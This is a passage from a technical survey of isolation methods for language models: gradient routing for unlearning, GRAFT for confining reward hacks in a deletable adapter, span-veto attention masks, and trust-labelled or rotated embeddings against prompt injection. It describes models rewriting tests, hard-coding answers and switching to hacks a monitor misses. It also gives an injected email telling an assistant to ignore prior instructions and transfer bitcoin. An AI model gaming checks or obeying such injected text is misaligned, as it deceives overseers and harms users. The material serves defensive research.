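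As with DEMix, low scores on forgotten subjects can't show that these paths are closed, partly because a single secret barely changes the average loss. Suppose the ablated model has memorised a ten-token password from the sensitive papers. A filtered model might give each token a probability of one in 20,000. If the password appears once in a million tokens of test text, the two models' average losses differ by about 0.0001, which is far too small to notice.

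The experiments also cover only one collection of virology papers, but noninterference has to hold for every collection, including one that someone has deliberately altered.

### LoRA on a filtered base

LoRA on a filtered base scored almost the same as GRAM in the main test, but it comes much closer to guaranteeing noninterference. The base learns only from general text, and deleting all the adapters restores exactly that base. Each adapter depends only on general text and text about its own subject, so a user with only the virology adapter gets noninterference for the other three subjects, as with fully separate experts.

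This requires the developer to choose the base's training schedule and settings without using the sensitive data. As with any filtering, it covers only correctly labeled documents.

GRAM could offer the same guarantee if p and q were both 0, each small batch were handled separately, and settings were chosen from general text alone. It would then amount to training adapters on a filtered base, except that the base would still be changing while the modules learned. The type of module seems to matter little. At 100 million parameters, the researchers tried both small feedforward modules and LoRA adapters with each training procedure, and only the procedure made much difference. A developer who wants the guarantee must therefore give up the shared learning, and may also lose the ability to combine modules cleanly.

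### NULLs: a set of neurons for each document

A concurrent method handles millions of sources, whereas GRAM handles a few subjects. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a source that someone might want removed. Their models, called NULLs, have 500 shared neurons in each feedforward layer and a pool of 8,000 more, called sinks. A random number generator seeded with the article's title picks 100 sinks to be active for that article.

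Training on an article updates both its sinks and the shared neurons. According to Ghosal and colleagues, a fact found in only one article still ends up mostly in the sinks, because updates from other articles keep disrupting what the shared neurons learn about it. Once the sinks predict the fact, little error remains for the shared neurons to learn from.

To forget an article, the system activates the sinks of the most similar other article instead. The model then lost facts found only in the removed article and kept those that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without it. Another test used a model trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. With the sinks for the books off, the model needed about as much fine-tuning to relearn the books as a model that had never seen them needed to learn them. Fine-tuning undid the effect of a standard unlearning method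 within ten steps.

NULLs are further from a guarantee than GRAM under the two-run test, because the shared neurons and attention layers learn from every article and are never frozen. The sinks also overlap, since each article activates 100 of the 8,000 and each sink is therefore shared by about 75,000 articles. Ghosal and colleagues found that more overlap led to slightly more leakage into the shared neurons. The design suits a publisher who wants an article's distinctive content removed, but it doesn't guarantee that the article has no influence.

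### Instruction tuning and finished models

Roland and colleagues trained their models only to predict text. They skipped the later stage of training in which developers teach models to follow instructions, so they don't know whether that stage would preserve or erode the separation. They also measured only prediction loss, not success at practical tasks. GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company says "we're not sure it ever will be".

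A later method, from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence on further training. It adds eight new experts to each layer of a finished mixture-of-experts model. Of the experts, hazardous text updates only the new ones and general text only the old ones, but both kinds of text update the router. The developer deletes the new experts before public release and keeps the full model for authorised users.

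Qwen3.5 initially scored 83% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. Deleting the new experts lowered the score only to 63%, because the old experts had learned much of the material before the method was applied. A round of RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations, lowered it to 32%.

The order of the later steps made a large difference. Fine-tuning this reduced model on ordinary instructions, without life-science data, brought the score back to 63%. Jin and colleagues got 43% by reattaching the new experts, fine-tuning the complete model, and deleting the experts again, apparently because the experts absorbed much of what fine-tuning would have restored. GRAM might also benefit from fine-tuning before deletion, though nobody has reported trying it. Neither version satisfies noninterference, since the original model had already learned from all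 the data.

### Re-deriving what is missing

Removing virology papers may achieve little if a capable model can work out their contents. A reader of Roland and colleagues' forum post asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can keep learning after deployment and re-derive missing knowledge. Someone replied that the question applies equally to data filtering, but argued that both would still help. A user who puts a large amount of virology in the prompt has to pay for processing it, and the company running the model can monitor prompts and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions.

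The reply works best for models that a company hosts. Nobody monitors prompts on a downloaded model, and the GRAM paper proposes, as one use, releasing models with the sensitive modules deleted. Monitoring also helps less if the request contains nothing suspicious and the model reasons its way to the answer from general biology it learned in training.

When a model seems to re-derive sensitive knowledge, it may have learned it from text that was not labeled as sensitive. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes had knowledge that seemed absent from their training data, such as basic French, and that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. Better labels would help catch such text, but a model could still combine permitted facts into a forbidden conclusion, and noninterference allows that too.

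## Routing flagged behaviour in reinforcement learning

GRAM and NULLs sort documents that existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data by attempting a task many times, so nobody can label the data in advance. A program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Some of these high-scoring attempts are cheats. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) applies gradient masks to this problem. Its method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), steers what the model learns from detected cheating into an adapter that the developer deletes before deployment.

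### Reward hacking and the monitor

A reward hack is an attempt that earns the reward without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces an environment that measures reward hacking exactly. The model gets a few numbers and a target, such as 44, 19 and 35 with the target 98, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it, and the reward is 1 if the solution passes that test. A separate check, not used in training, determines whether the expression solves the original problem. An attempt is a hack if it earns the reward but fails this check, as when the model rewrites the test to accept a wrong expression.

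The problem is common outside such environments. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that tamper with the automated tests of their work or hard-code answers to them. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026).

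A monitor is a program that reads the attempts and flags suspected hacks. Its verdict serves as a security label, but it is less reliable than a repository's access rule because a monitor may miss the same kind of hack every time. If the developer penalises or discards flagged attempts, undetected hacks still earn full reward, and training can move the model towards them.

### Two adapters and three kinds of attempt

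GRAFT freezes the weights of a finished language model and adds two adapters of equal size to every feedforward layer. The retained adapter stays in the deployed model, and the developer deletes the removable one after training. During training, both adapters are active when the model attempts problems in the target environment, where hacking is possible. Only the retained adapter is active when the model attempts problems in an anchor environment, which is usually a similar one without opportunities to hack.

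| Attempt | Active adapters | Adapters that the attempt updates |
|---|---|---|
| Target environment, unflagged | Both | Both |
| Target environment, flagged | Both | Removable only, at double strength |
| Anchor environment | Retained only | Retained only |

Flagged attempts keep their full reward. The doubling makes up for the missing update to the retained adapter. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged hacks less than unflagged ones, which would in effect penalize hacks for being flagged.

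The size of each update comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from an attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. GRAFT changes the mean:

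advantage = (reward − mean of the group's unflagged rewards) / (standard deviation of all the group's rewards)

Flagged hacks usually earn high rewards. If they counted towards the mean reward, the unflagged attempts would have negative advantages on average. Ward and colleagues found that this made the deployed model's performance less stable.

They also tried LoRA adapters, which confined the behaviour less well. Two LoRA adapters add their changes to the same weight matrix, so an unflagged attempt tends to push both in the same direction. By contrast, the type of module had mattered little in GRAM.

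### The Qwen3-8B test

The main test used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in Countdown-Code. Following Khalifa and colleagues, Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned it on example solutions that included a few hacks, so that it would sometimes hack. The resulting base model hacked on 4.7% of attempts. The monitor caught every attempt that replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other kind of hack. The anchor environment was a set of LeetCode programming problems.

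| Model | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 4.7% |
| Reward penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, both adapters active | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, removable adapter deleted | 1.6% |

The penalised model stopped using the hack that the monitor could detect and instead learned to remove one of the test's rules. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that this model did not hack.

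On a version of the task where hacking is impossible, GRAFT's deployed model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the base model. The unrouted version solved about as many but kept hacking, so without the mask, deleting half of the new weights did not stop the hacking. GRAFT's lead over inoculation prompting disappeared when only half of the prompts allowed hacking. Inoculation prompting is a simpler method that asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and drops the request at deployment.

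### Smaller and larger models

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, in six toy environments, with tasks such as adding numbers, sorting lists and answering questions about cities. In one, the model earns 1 point for a correct answer about an object. On questions about colour, it also earns 0.1 for each of four needless words, including "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detects three of the four. After training with a penalty, the model consistently used the fourth.

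Across the six environments, models trained with penalties or filtering still hacked, almost always in ways the monitor missed. GRAFT's deployed models hacked less than those from any other method tested. On average they did better than the base model at the intended tasks, but often worse than the models trained with penalties. GRAFT also led to less hacking than penalties did when the monitor flagged only a random half, quarter or tenth of the hacks it could recognise.

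The largest test used ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents working on programming tasks, and half of the records contained hacks. A fifth of these hacks were labelled and updated only the removable adapter, while nearly all the other records updated both adapters. The researchers then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling it to look for shortcuts.

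With that prompt, GRAFT's model never hacked, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on roughly 30% of tasks, and the unrouted version hacked on about 80%. GRAFT's model solved as many tasks correctly as the one trained on filtered data. Without the prompt, most methods hacked on less than about 5% of tasks, and the unrouted version solved more tasks than GRAFT's model. These results come from only one trained model per method. Ward and colleagues also point out that a model that refuses to look for shortcuts when told to is failing to follow instructions, which a developer may not want.

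### Anchor training

In the target environment, the retained adapter always works alongside the removable one, so without the anchor environment, training would never directly optimise the model that users get. In Countdown-Code, leaving out the anchor made no significant difference. The deployed model solved 77.8% of problems without it and 79.2% with it, compared with 60.2% for the base model. (GRAFT's gain here is 19 points, somewhat more than the 16 the paper reports elsewhere.) But in the toy environments, performance without anchor training fell almost to zero in two cases and below the base model in a third.

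A good anchor environment must be free of hacks but similar enough to the target environment for skills to transfer. The researchers struggled to design one for the toy tasks, so they used the target environment with only the retained adapter active and a penalty for flagged attempts. These anchor attempts made up 128 of the 640 attempts in each step. Flagged anchor attempts updated the retained adapter directly, and the monitor's verdict was part of the reward.

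In another, cleaner comparison, the anchor consisted only of prompts that did not allow hacking. GRAFT's deployed models did not hack, even with 16 target attempts for every anchor attempt, but much of their improvement at the tasks may have come from the anchor prompts.

### How flagged attempts reach the retained adapter

Even with a hack-free anchor, the mask does not make the retained adapter independent of flagged attempts. Testing this with two runs takes care, because the model's behaviour determines its later training data. One can pause training just after the monitor flags an attempt, then continue it twice with the same random draws, once unchanged and once with the attempt or its reward replaced by another that the monitor would also flag. Noninterference requires both runs to produce the same retained adapter.

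The result can differ because flagged attempts change the removable adapter, which helps produce every later attempt in the target environment. If a flagged hack earns a high reward, later groups contain more hacks and fewer honest attempts for the retained adapter to learn from. In one version of the sorting environment, the model tried to hack on every kind of prompt, so there were no honest attempts to reinforce and the retained adapter didn't learn to sort.

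Honest attempts can also carry traces of hacking. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to pass coding tests even if that meant special-casing its solutions. They discarded every hack and fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 honest solutions, without the prompt. This increased hacking, perhaps because the reasoning in half of the solutions mentioned the tests. When they kept the prompt during fine-tuning, hacking decreased. GRAFT is closer to this second case because the removable adapter stays active during the update, so the experiment doesn't show that honest attempts make GRAFT's models hack more.

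The removable adapter also changes how much the retained adapter learns from each attempt. Suppose the model has to choose between a hack and an honest solution, and the probability of the hack is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r + f)))

where r comes from the retained adapter and f from the removable one. With an advantage of 1, a hack raises r in proportion to 1 − p, and an honest solution lowers it in proportion to p. Suppose r and f both start at 0, so p is 0.5, and flagged hacks then raise f until p is 0.9. An unflagged hack now raises r by 0.1 units instead of 0.5, while an honest solution lowers it by 0.9 instead of 0.5.

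The retained adapter can therefore learn to counteract the removable one, much as the retain weight fell below zero in the two-weight example. This may explain why GRAFT's Qwen3-32B model hacked less than the model trained on perfectly filtered data. If so, flagged data did affect the deployed weights, but it reduced hacking, which the developer would want.

Flagged rewards can also affect the advantage through the standard deviation in its formula, which includes them even though the mean does not. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation for rewards of 0 or 1 as √(k(G − k)) / G, where G is the number of attempts in a group and k is the number that earn the reward. Suppose a group has two unflagged attempts, with rewards of 1 and 0, and two flagged hacks, one of which might earn nothing because of a formatting mistake.

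| Rewards of the two flagged attempts | Mean of unflagged rewards | Standard deviation of all four | Advantages of the two unflagged attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | +1.15 and −1.15 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | +1.00 and −1.00 |

Both rows contain the same unflagged attempts, but their effect on the retained adapter is 15% larger in the first row. Each training step combines many problems, so the flagged rewards change how much this problem counts relative to the others.

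A developer can close this path by computing the standard deviation from unflagged rewards only, which gives 0.5 in both rows. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, would also close it. But the division gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems, and in one of Bay and Yearick's training runs, GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled.

If the monitor flags all but one attempt in a group, the remaining attempt's reward equals the unflagged mean. Its advantage is then zero, so the retained adapter learns nothing from it, even if it is a perfect solution.

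Flagged attempts can also affect the retained adapter through the optimiser. GRAFT uses a version of Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the usual size of its gradient. For the retained adapter, this estimate includes the gradients that flagged attempts would have contributed without the mask. Suppose unflagged attempts give one of its weights a steady gradient of 1, and flagged attempts would have added another 1. Adam then divides by 2 instead of 1, so the weight moves half as far. Because this scaling differs from weight to weight, it can change the direction of the whole update as well as its size.

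To close all these paths, the developer would have to generate the retained adapter's training attempts without the removable adapter, keep the removable adapter off during the update, and calculate all scaling from unflagged attempts. The removable adapter would then serve no purpose for the deployed model. The method would amount to filtering, which left undetected hacks in place in the toy environments.

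### Hacks that the monitor misses

Noninterference would not limit the effect of unflagged hacks. The monitor labels them as permitted, so they update both adapters and can teach the deployed model to hack even if every path from flagged attempts to that model is closed.

GRAFT's success therefore depends on how often undetected hacks occur and how much the retained adapter learns from each. Ward and colleagues suggest three ways the removable adapter might help. First, a model that already earns the reward with a detected hack gains little from trying others. This seems to have happened with Qwen3-8B, where undetected kinds of hack never became established. Second, the removable adapter may already make undetected hacks likely, which shrinks their updates, as in the example with p at 0.9. Third, it may absorb part of what the model learns from them, but the evidence for this is weak, because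 gradient sizes in toy environments did not clearly differ between the two adapters.

The last two explanations require the removable adapter to learn something general about hacking, and sometimes it does. The researchers tested the trained Qwen3-8B on a hackable version of LeetCode. With both adapters active, it hacked on 39.6% of attempts, mostly by hard-coding expected answers, a hack that Countdown-Code doesn't allow. The rate was 9.9% with the removable adapter deleted, and 11.5% for the base model. But in four of five variants with less familiar prompts, hacking stayed close to the base model's rate even with both adapters active.

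GRAFT can fail when what the removable adapter learns doesn't generalise to the hacks that the monitor misses. In the addition environment, the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time when the researchers swapped the words that the monitor recognised with those it missed. The reinforcement learning tests used only simple rules as monitors, with blind spots that the researchers had chosen, and GRAFT has not yet been tested there with a language model as the monitor.

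A developer may have no labels for a new kind of hack. The post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to work with almost no labels by initialising one of two adapters to attract the gradients from hacks. This suppressed about 63% of hacking, whereas earlier methods with labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

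## Attention masks that block marked text

The methods so far control which training data can shape an answer. Text in the prompt reaches an answer through attention links, which a programmer can cut without retraining the model. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, cuts these links so that a language model ignores a marked passage, called a span. The span stays in the document between two delimiters, where people can still read it, but nothing the model computes outside the span depends on the words inside it. Russinovich calls the method a span veto.

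In a news article about a low-cost breathing machine, a marked span says that traditional machines can cost upwards of $6,000. When asked about the usual cost, the model Gemma-3-4B normally gives that figure, but with the veto on, it replies that the document doesn't state the cost. In another article, the $60 million price of a football stadium appears both inside and outside a marked span, and the model still gives the right price with the veto on because the veto blocks only the marked passage.

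### One attention step

A hard mask blocks the marked span by setting attention weights to exactly zero. Wherever position i is outside the span and position j is inside it, the mask replaces the score sᵢⱼ with −∞ in every layer and attention head. Because exp(−∞) is 0, token j gets no weight and adds nothing to the sum that normalizes the other tokens' weights.

Suppose a position attends to three tokens with equal scores and values 2, 10 and 4, and the token with value 10 is marked. Without the mask, the output is (2 + 10 + 4) / 3, or about 5.33. With the mask, it is (2 + 4) / 2 = 3, and it would still be 3 if the marked value were 1,000.

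The mask has to act on the score because scores also depend on content. Suppose a programmer instead set the marked token's value to zero but let it keep its share. With equal scores, the result would be (2 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2. But if different marked text made exp(s) four times as large for this token as for the others, each of the others would get a share of one sixth, and the result would fall to 1. Lowering the score by a finite amount isn't enough either, because exp(s) stays above zero. Subtracting 12, for example, multiplies exp(s) by about six millionths.

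The mask stops only tokens outside the marked span from attending to tokens inside it. Tokens inside the span can still attend to each other and to the text before them. If a document has no marked span, the model processes it as usual.

### Relays through other tokens

The mask has to block attention to the marked span from every position outside it, including positions that don't produce the answer. Otherwise, information from the span can reach the answer through another token's activations.

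In a simplified network, each layer replaces a position's number with the average of the numbers it reads. Three tokens start at 2, 10 and 4, followed by an answer position that reads the tokens before it. The mask stops only the answer position from reading the marked second token. In the first layer, the third token averages all three numbers. In the second layer, the answer position averages this result with the first token's 2.

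| Marked value | Third token after layer 1 | Answer after layer 2 | Answer after layer 2 if the mask covers every outside position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.33 | 3.67 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 15.33 | 8.67 | 2.5 |

The answer position never attended to the marked token directly, yet its result changed from 3.67 to 8.67. With the full mask, the third token averages only 2 and 4 in the first layer, so it can't pass on any information from the marked token. The mask also has to cover every layer, because positions outside the marked span could attend to it directly in any layer the mask missed.

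### The proof

Let S be the set of marked positions, and let hᵢ(n) be the activations at position i after layer n. Take two prompts that have the same text outside S. Inside S their text may differ, but the span has the same number of tokens and the same position in both. Russinovich proves that hᵢ(n) is the same for both prompts, for every layer n and every position i outside S, under two conditions:

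- No information passes from a marked position to an outside position in any layer.
- The computation is deterministic and batch-invariant, meaning that the result for one request doesn't depend on what else the server is processing at the same time.

The proof is by induction over the layers. Before the first layer, the activations at position i depend only on the token there and on its position, and both are the same in the two prompts. Now suppose that all outside activations are equal after layer n. The next layer computes

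hᵢ(n + 1) = F( hᵢ(n), Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ )

where the sum covers only the positions j outside S that i may read, and F stands for the rest of the layer, which handles each position separately. The shares αᵢⱼ and the values vⱼ come entirely from outside activations, which are equal by assumption. So hᵢ(n + 1) is equal too, and the argument carries on to the last layer.

Both prompts therefore give the same probabilities for the next token. With the same random draw, they also produce the same token. That token becomes a new outside position, so the same argument applies to each later token in the answer.

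The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it needs no training and holds even for a badly trained model. Russinovich also found that someone who tampers with a model's weights can make it silently ignore marked text, so any deliberate blocking should happen in the serving software, where others can check it.

### Length and position

The proof compares only spans with the same number of tokens. If a marked diagnosis changes from "flu" to a name with more tokens, every later token shifts position. Because the model uses token positions in its calculations, the answer can change even though no token outside the span attended to the diagnosis.

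An operator can hide a span's length by padding it with filler tokens. Russinovich suggests padding spans to one of several fixed lengths. The padded length would still reveal roughly how long the text is, so hiding the length completely requires padding all spans to the same length. Padding also doesn't hide that a document contains a span, because the delimiters remain visible.

If the tokeniser merged a delimiter with the first letters of the marked text, the resulting token would depend on the span but sit outside it, so Russinovich's software checks for such merges. An attacker who can write a closing delimiter inside the span could end it early and leave the rest of the text readable, so the operator should neutralise any delimiters in untrusted text or choose random ones that the attacker can't guess.

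### Recurrent layers and caches

Some newer models combine attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running state from each position to the next. Suppose the state halves at every step before the layer adds the new input. Inputs of 2, 10 and 4 give states of 2, 11 and 9.5. If the 10 comes from marked text, it is mixed into the last state, and the layer has no separate link that a mask could remove.

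Russinovich handles these layers with a two-pass method that recomputes the state as if the marked inputs were absent and gives the result to outside positions. In the example, skipping the marked step takes the state directly from 2 to 5, whatever the marked value was. Five of the ten models Russinovich tested needed this method.

Information can also leak through a cache. Servers save the attention keys and values of text they have already processed so that they don't have to compute them again. If one user is allowed to read a span and another isn't, reusing the first user's cache for the second can leak the span even if the server now masks it. As in the relay example, later tokens attended to the span when the cache was made, so their saved keys and values already depend on it. Operators need a separate cache for each group of users with the same permissions.

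### Rounding and expert routing

The proof assumes that equal inputs give equal results, but computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers usually process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes this effect in attention, where the batch size can change how the program splits up the sum over earlier tokens, even when the request stays the same.

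The differences can change the text a model generates. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and always chose the most probable next token. It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels (low-level GPU routines that fix the order of addition), all 1,000 responses were identical.

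Batch invariance slows inference. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions, compared with 26 seconds normally. *LLM-42* (2026) calls the approach a poor fit for real services and suggests that this slowdown may be why operators use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification. The kernels in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) give each request bit-for-bit the same result in any batch of 1 to 64 during text generation.

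In a model without separate experts, these rounding differences come mainly from server load. They make the veto harder to verify but reveal little about a span of fixed length. In a mixture-of-experts model, the marked text can cause them. *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026) explains that each expert multiplies a matrix that has one row for each token the router sent it. Different marked text may go to different experts, so an expert that also serves tokens outside the marked text may get a matrix of a different size and add its numbers in a different order.

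This probably explains why gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, kept exact equality only when Russinovich made every expert process every token. The size of each matrix then doesn't depend on the text, but the computer does a lot of extra work running experts that the router would have skipped.

Some models also limit how many tokens an expert accepts. A marked token can then take a place that an outside token would have had, which changes the calculation itself as well as the rounding. This can also happen between users, since a token's experts may depend on other requests in the batch (*DiFR*, 2025). *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that under favourable conditions an attacker could use this dependence to recover another user's prompt.

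Anyone who can see how many tokens each expert received may also learn something about the text. In *CipherGenome* (2026), a simple classifier given only these counts identified which of 16 groups of organisms a stretch of DNA came from 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Partial padding of the counts lowered the classifier's accuracy to 8.9%, and full padding removed the leak but took 2.71 times the computing resources. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) recommends treating records of expert choices as sensitive. A span veto alone doesn't hide these choices, because the model still processes the marked tokens.

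### Checks on ten models

Russinovich tested the veto on ten models with between 0.5 billion and 120 billion parameters, including models from Google, Alibaba, IBM and OpenAI. Each model went through four tests:

- Replacing the marked text with other text of the same length left every outside activation identical to the last bit.
- The attention weight from outside positions to the span was exactly zero.
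- Documents without a span gave identical results with the veto on and off.
- The model answered eight questions whose answers appeared only in a span. Without the veto it got all eight right, and with the veto it got none.

All ten models passed. The first test can cover only some of the possible texts, but the proof covers the rest if its conditions hold on the machine in use. The questions are much weaker evidence and, like the tests of deleted experts, could not establish independence by themselves. In a further test on three models, Russinovich replaced the marked text in 40 documents with random tokens, and the scores for the next token did not change at all. The attention weight also stayed at exactly zero when Gemma-3-4B ran with its weights rounded to four bits.

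The veto also provides a baseline for other measurements of leakage. With the veto on, answers still contained about 5% of the short word sequences in the hidden spans, because the spans shared common phrases with the rest of the document. Without this baseline, a researcher could mistake the overlap for a leak.

### Contextual Integrity Verification

Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, proposes masking by trust level. The system, Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV), labels each token according to its source. The developer's system prompt has a trust level of 100, the user's message 80, and a web page 20, with tools and documents in between. A cryptographic tag on each token makes tampering with its label detectable, and the mask then blocks some of the links between levels. Gupta prints the rule as

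score(i, j) = −∞ if trust(i) < trust(j)

where i is the position that reads and j is the position it reads from. A web token therefore can't read the system prompt, but a user's token can read the web page. This is a confidentiality rule, because it keeps text from reaching less trusted positions. The paper's theorem, however, is about integrity. It claims that if trust(p) < trust(q), the text at p has no effect on the final activations at q.

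A two-token example shows that the rule doesn't support the theorem. Suppose a web token with value 2 comes first, followed by a user token with value 4. The rule lets the user token read the web token, because 80 is not less than 20. With equal scores, the user token averages the two values and gets 3. If the web token's value changes to 10, the user token gets 7, although under the theorem its result should not change.

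The proof reverses two positions. The weight α(p, q) is the share that p takes from q, so information flows from p to q through α(q, p), which the rule does not mask. Gupta instead concludes that nothing flows from p to q because the mask sets α(p, q) to zero. The rule is unlikely to be a misprint, because the paper's figure and its description of the mask use the same direction.

With the inequality reversed, each position would read only text at least as trusted as itself, and the theorem would hold by the same kind of induction as for the span veto. But the theorem would not protect the answer. CIV gives each generated token the lowest trust level in the text so far, so if the prompt includes a web page, the generated tokens have level 20 and may read the page, including any instructions hidden in it. The theorem would cover only the activations for the system prompt and the user's message.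 Language models that read from left to right already protect trusted text that comes before untrusted text, as *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) points out for system prompts. The reversed rule would add protection only for trusted text that comes later, such as a follow-up question.

The rule as printed would be worse for answers about web pages, because generated tokens at level 20 could attend to the page and its hidden instructions but not to the system prompt or the user's question.

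Gupta tested CIV with two sets of attack prompts, one of 100 and one of 246. The attacks succeeded 54% and 48% of the time without protection, and none succeeded with CIV. On ten harmless tasks, 93.1% of the output tokens matched those of the unprotected model, but the average response took 9.2 seconds instead of 4.4.

The printed rule could explain part of this result. If a user's message asks for the secret system prompt, neither the message nor the answer can attend to that prompt, so the attack fails. But the tests also included hidden instructions in web pages, and the rule does not stop those from affecting an answer. Either the tested code used a different rule or something else stopped these attacks.

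It is also unclear whether the mask covers every layer. Gupta reports patching "20 decoder layers" of Llama-3-8B, which has 32. If the other 12 had no mask, any of them could have let forbidden information through. In tests of weaker versions, a soft mask allowed 1.2% of attacks to succeed, and leaving trust labels out of the cache allowed 9.4%. These figures suggest that implementation details matter. Gupta doesn't report a direct test of noninterference, which would check whether activations stay identical when the untrusted text changes.

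### What exact blocking costs

A hard mask can stop a hidden instruction only by blocking the text that contains it. If a user asks for a summary of an untrusted web page and the operator has marked the whole page, the model has nothing to summarise. Marking only the instruction would solve this, but someone would have to find it first, and the attacker wants it to look like ordinary text.

Blocking text can also leave a gap that confuses the model. Russinovich had models review 18 code files in which the veto hid part of the code. The models often flagged a function as incomplete, or guessed from its visible first line what might be wrong with it. They reported a security flaw in 28% to 44% of the files, compared with 17% when they read harmless versions in full.

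The veto makes more sense when the model should not use the text at all. Russinovich suggests using it in a law firm whose lawyers share one assistant but may not draw on each other's cases, and in decisions that must not depend on a protected characteristic. Even with the characteristic blocked, the model could infer it from other details, such as an address. Russinovich hasn't tested either use in practice.

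Deleting the text is simpler if a trusted program can remove it before the model receives the document. Deletion also hides the text's length and, if it leaves no trace, that the text existed. Russinovich recommends the veto when the document has to stay intact or different users may read different parts of it. An operator who needs facts from untrusted text but wants the model to ignore any instructions in it needs another approach. One option is to train the model to attend less to such text, which gives no exact guarantee. Another is to keep the text outside the main model and have a separate component extract the facts.

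## Learned separation of trusted and untrusted text

To summarise an untrusted web page safely, a model has to use facts from the page but ignore any commands in it. Researchers call this instruction–data separation. Several recent designs mark untrusted tokens for the model and rely on training to make it treat them as data.

### Prompt injection

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an email assistant to find the details of a talk in last week's emails. In one of those emails, an attacker tells the assistant to ignore all prior instructions and transfer one bitcoin. If the assistant obeys, the prompt injection has succeeded, even though the attacker never changed the user's request. This injection is indirect because the command arrives in text that the application fetches, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types it into the prompt.

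An ordinary model gives a word the same embedding whatever its source, so it has to infer from context whether "transfer" belongs to a command it should obey. Developers can put delimiters around untrusted text, but attackers can imitate the delimiters. In ASIDE and the two later designs discussed here, the application labels each token by its source and passes the label to the model separately, so an attacker who writes an email can't choose how it is labeled.

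Noninterference would be too strict a goal here, because a good summary changes when the page changes. The page should affect the content of the summary but not which task the model carries out. That distinction is hard to define exactly for ordinary language, so researchers mostly measure how often attacks succeed.

### ASIDE

ASIDE gives data and instructions different embeddings. It takes the numbers in a data token's embedding two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. The rotation is fixed, but Zverev and colleagues fine-tune all the model's weights on about 52,000 examples, none of which contains an attack.

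The baselines for ASIDE had the same training but used only delimiters and a prompt to mark the data. Across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, ASIDE lowered average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9% on a benchmark of commands hidden in text, but only from 45% to 36% on a set that placed the command both before and after the data. Usefulness changed little, except that Mistral 7B carried out 25% of instructions in one test instead of 45%.

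The label affects the model's behaviour. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected commands the embeddings of instructions, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed them almost twice as often. But the rotation is reversible, so everything in the data can still reach the answer, and only training discourages the model from obeying commands in the data. All the attacks in these tests were fixed in advance rather than adapted to ASIDE.

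In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) later trained an ASIDE version of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks for agents that use tools. Without attacks, the ASIDE version solved 9 of 95 tasks, while the original model solved about two thirds. Most of the failures occurred because the ASIDE version didn't call any tool. No attacks succeeded, but that may be partly because the model rarely acted. ASIDE's inventors had designed it for single exchanges, not for agents.

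### Provenance labels and an attention bias

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) distinguishes four sources: the system prompt, the model's own earlier output, the user, and untrusted external text. It adds the label in two places:

input = token embedding + α · source embedding

attention score = usual score + B(source of the reading token, source of the token it reads)

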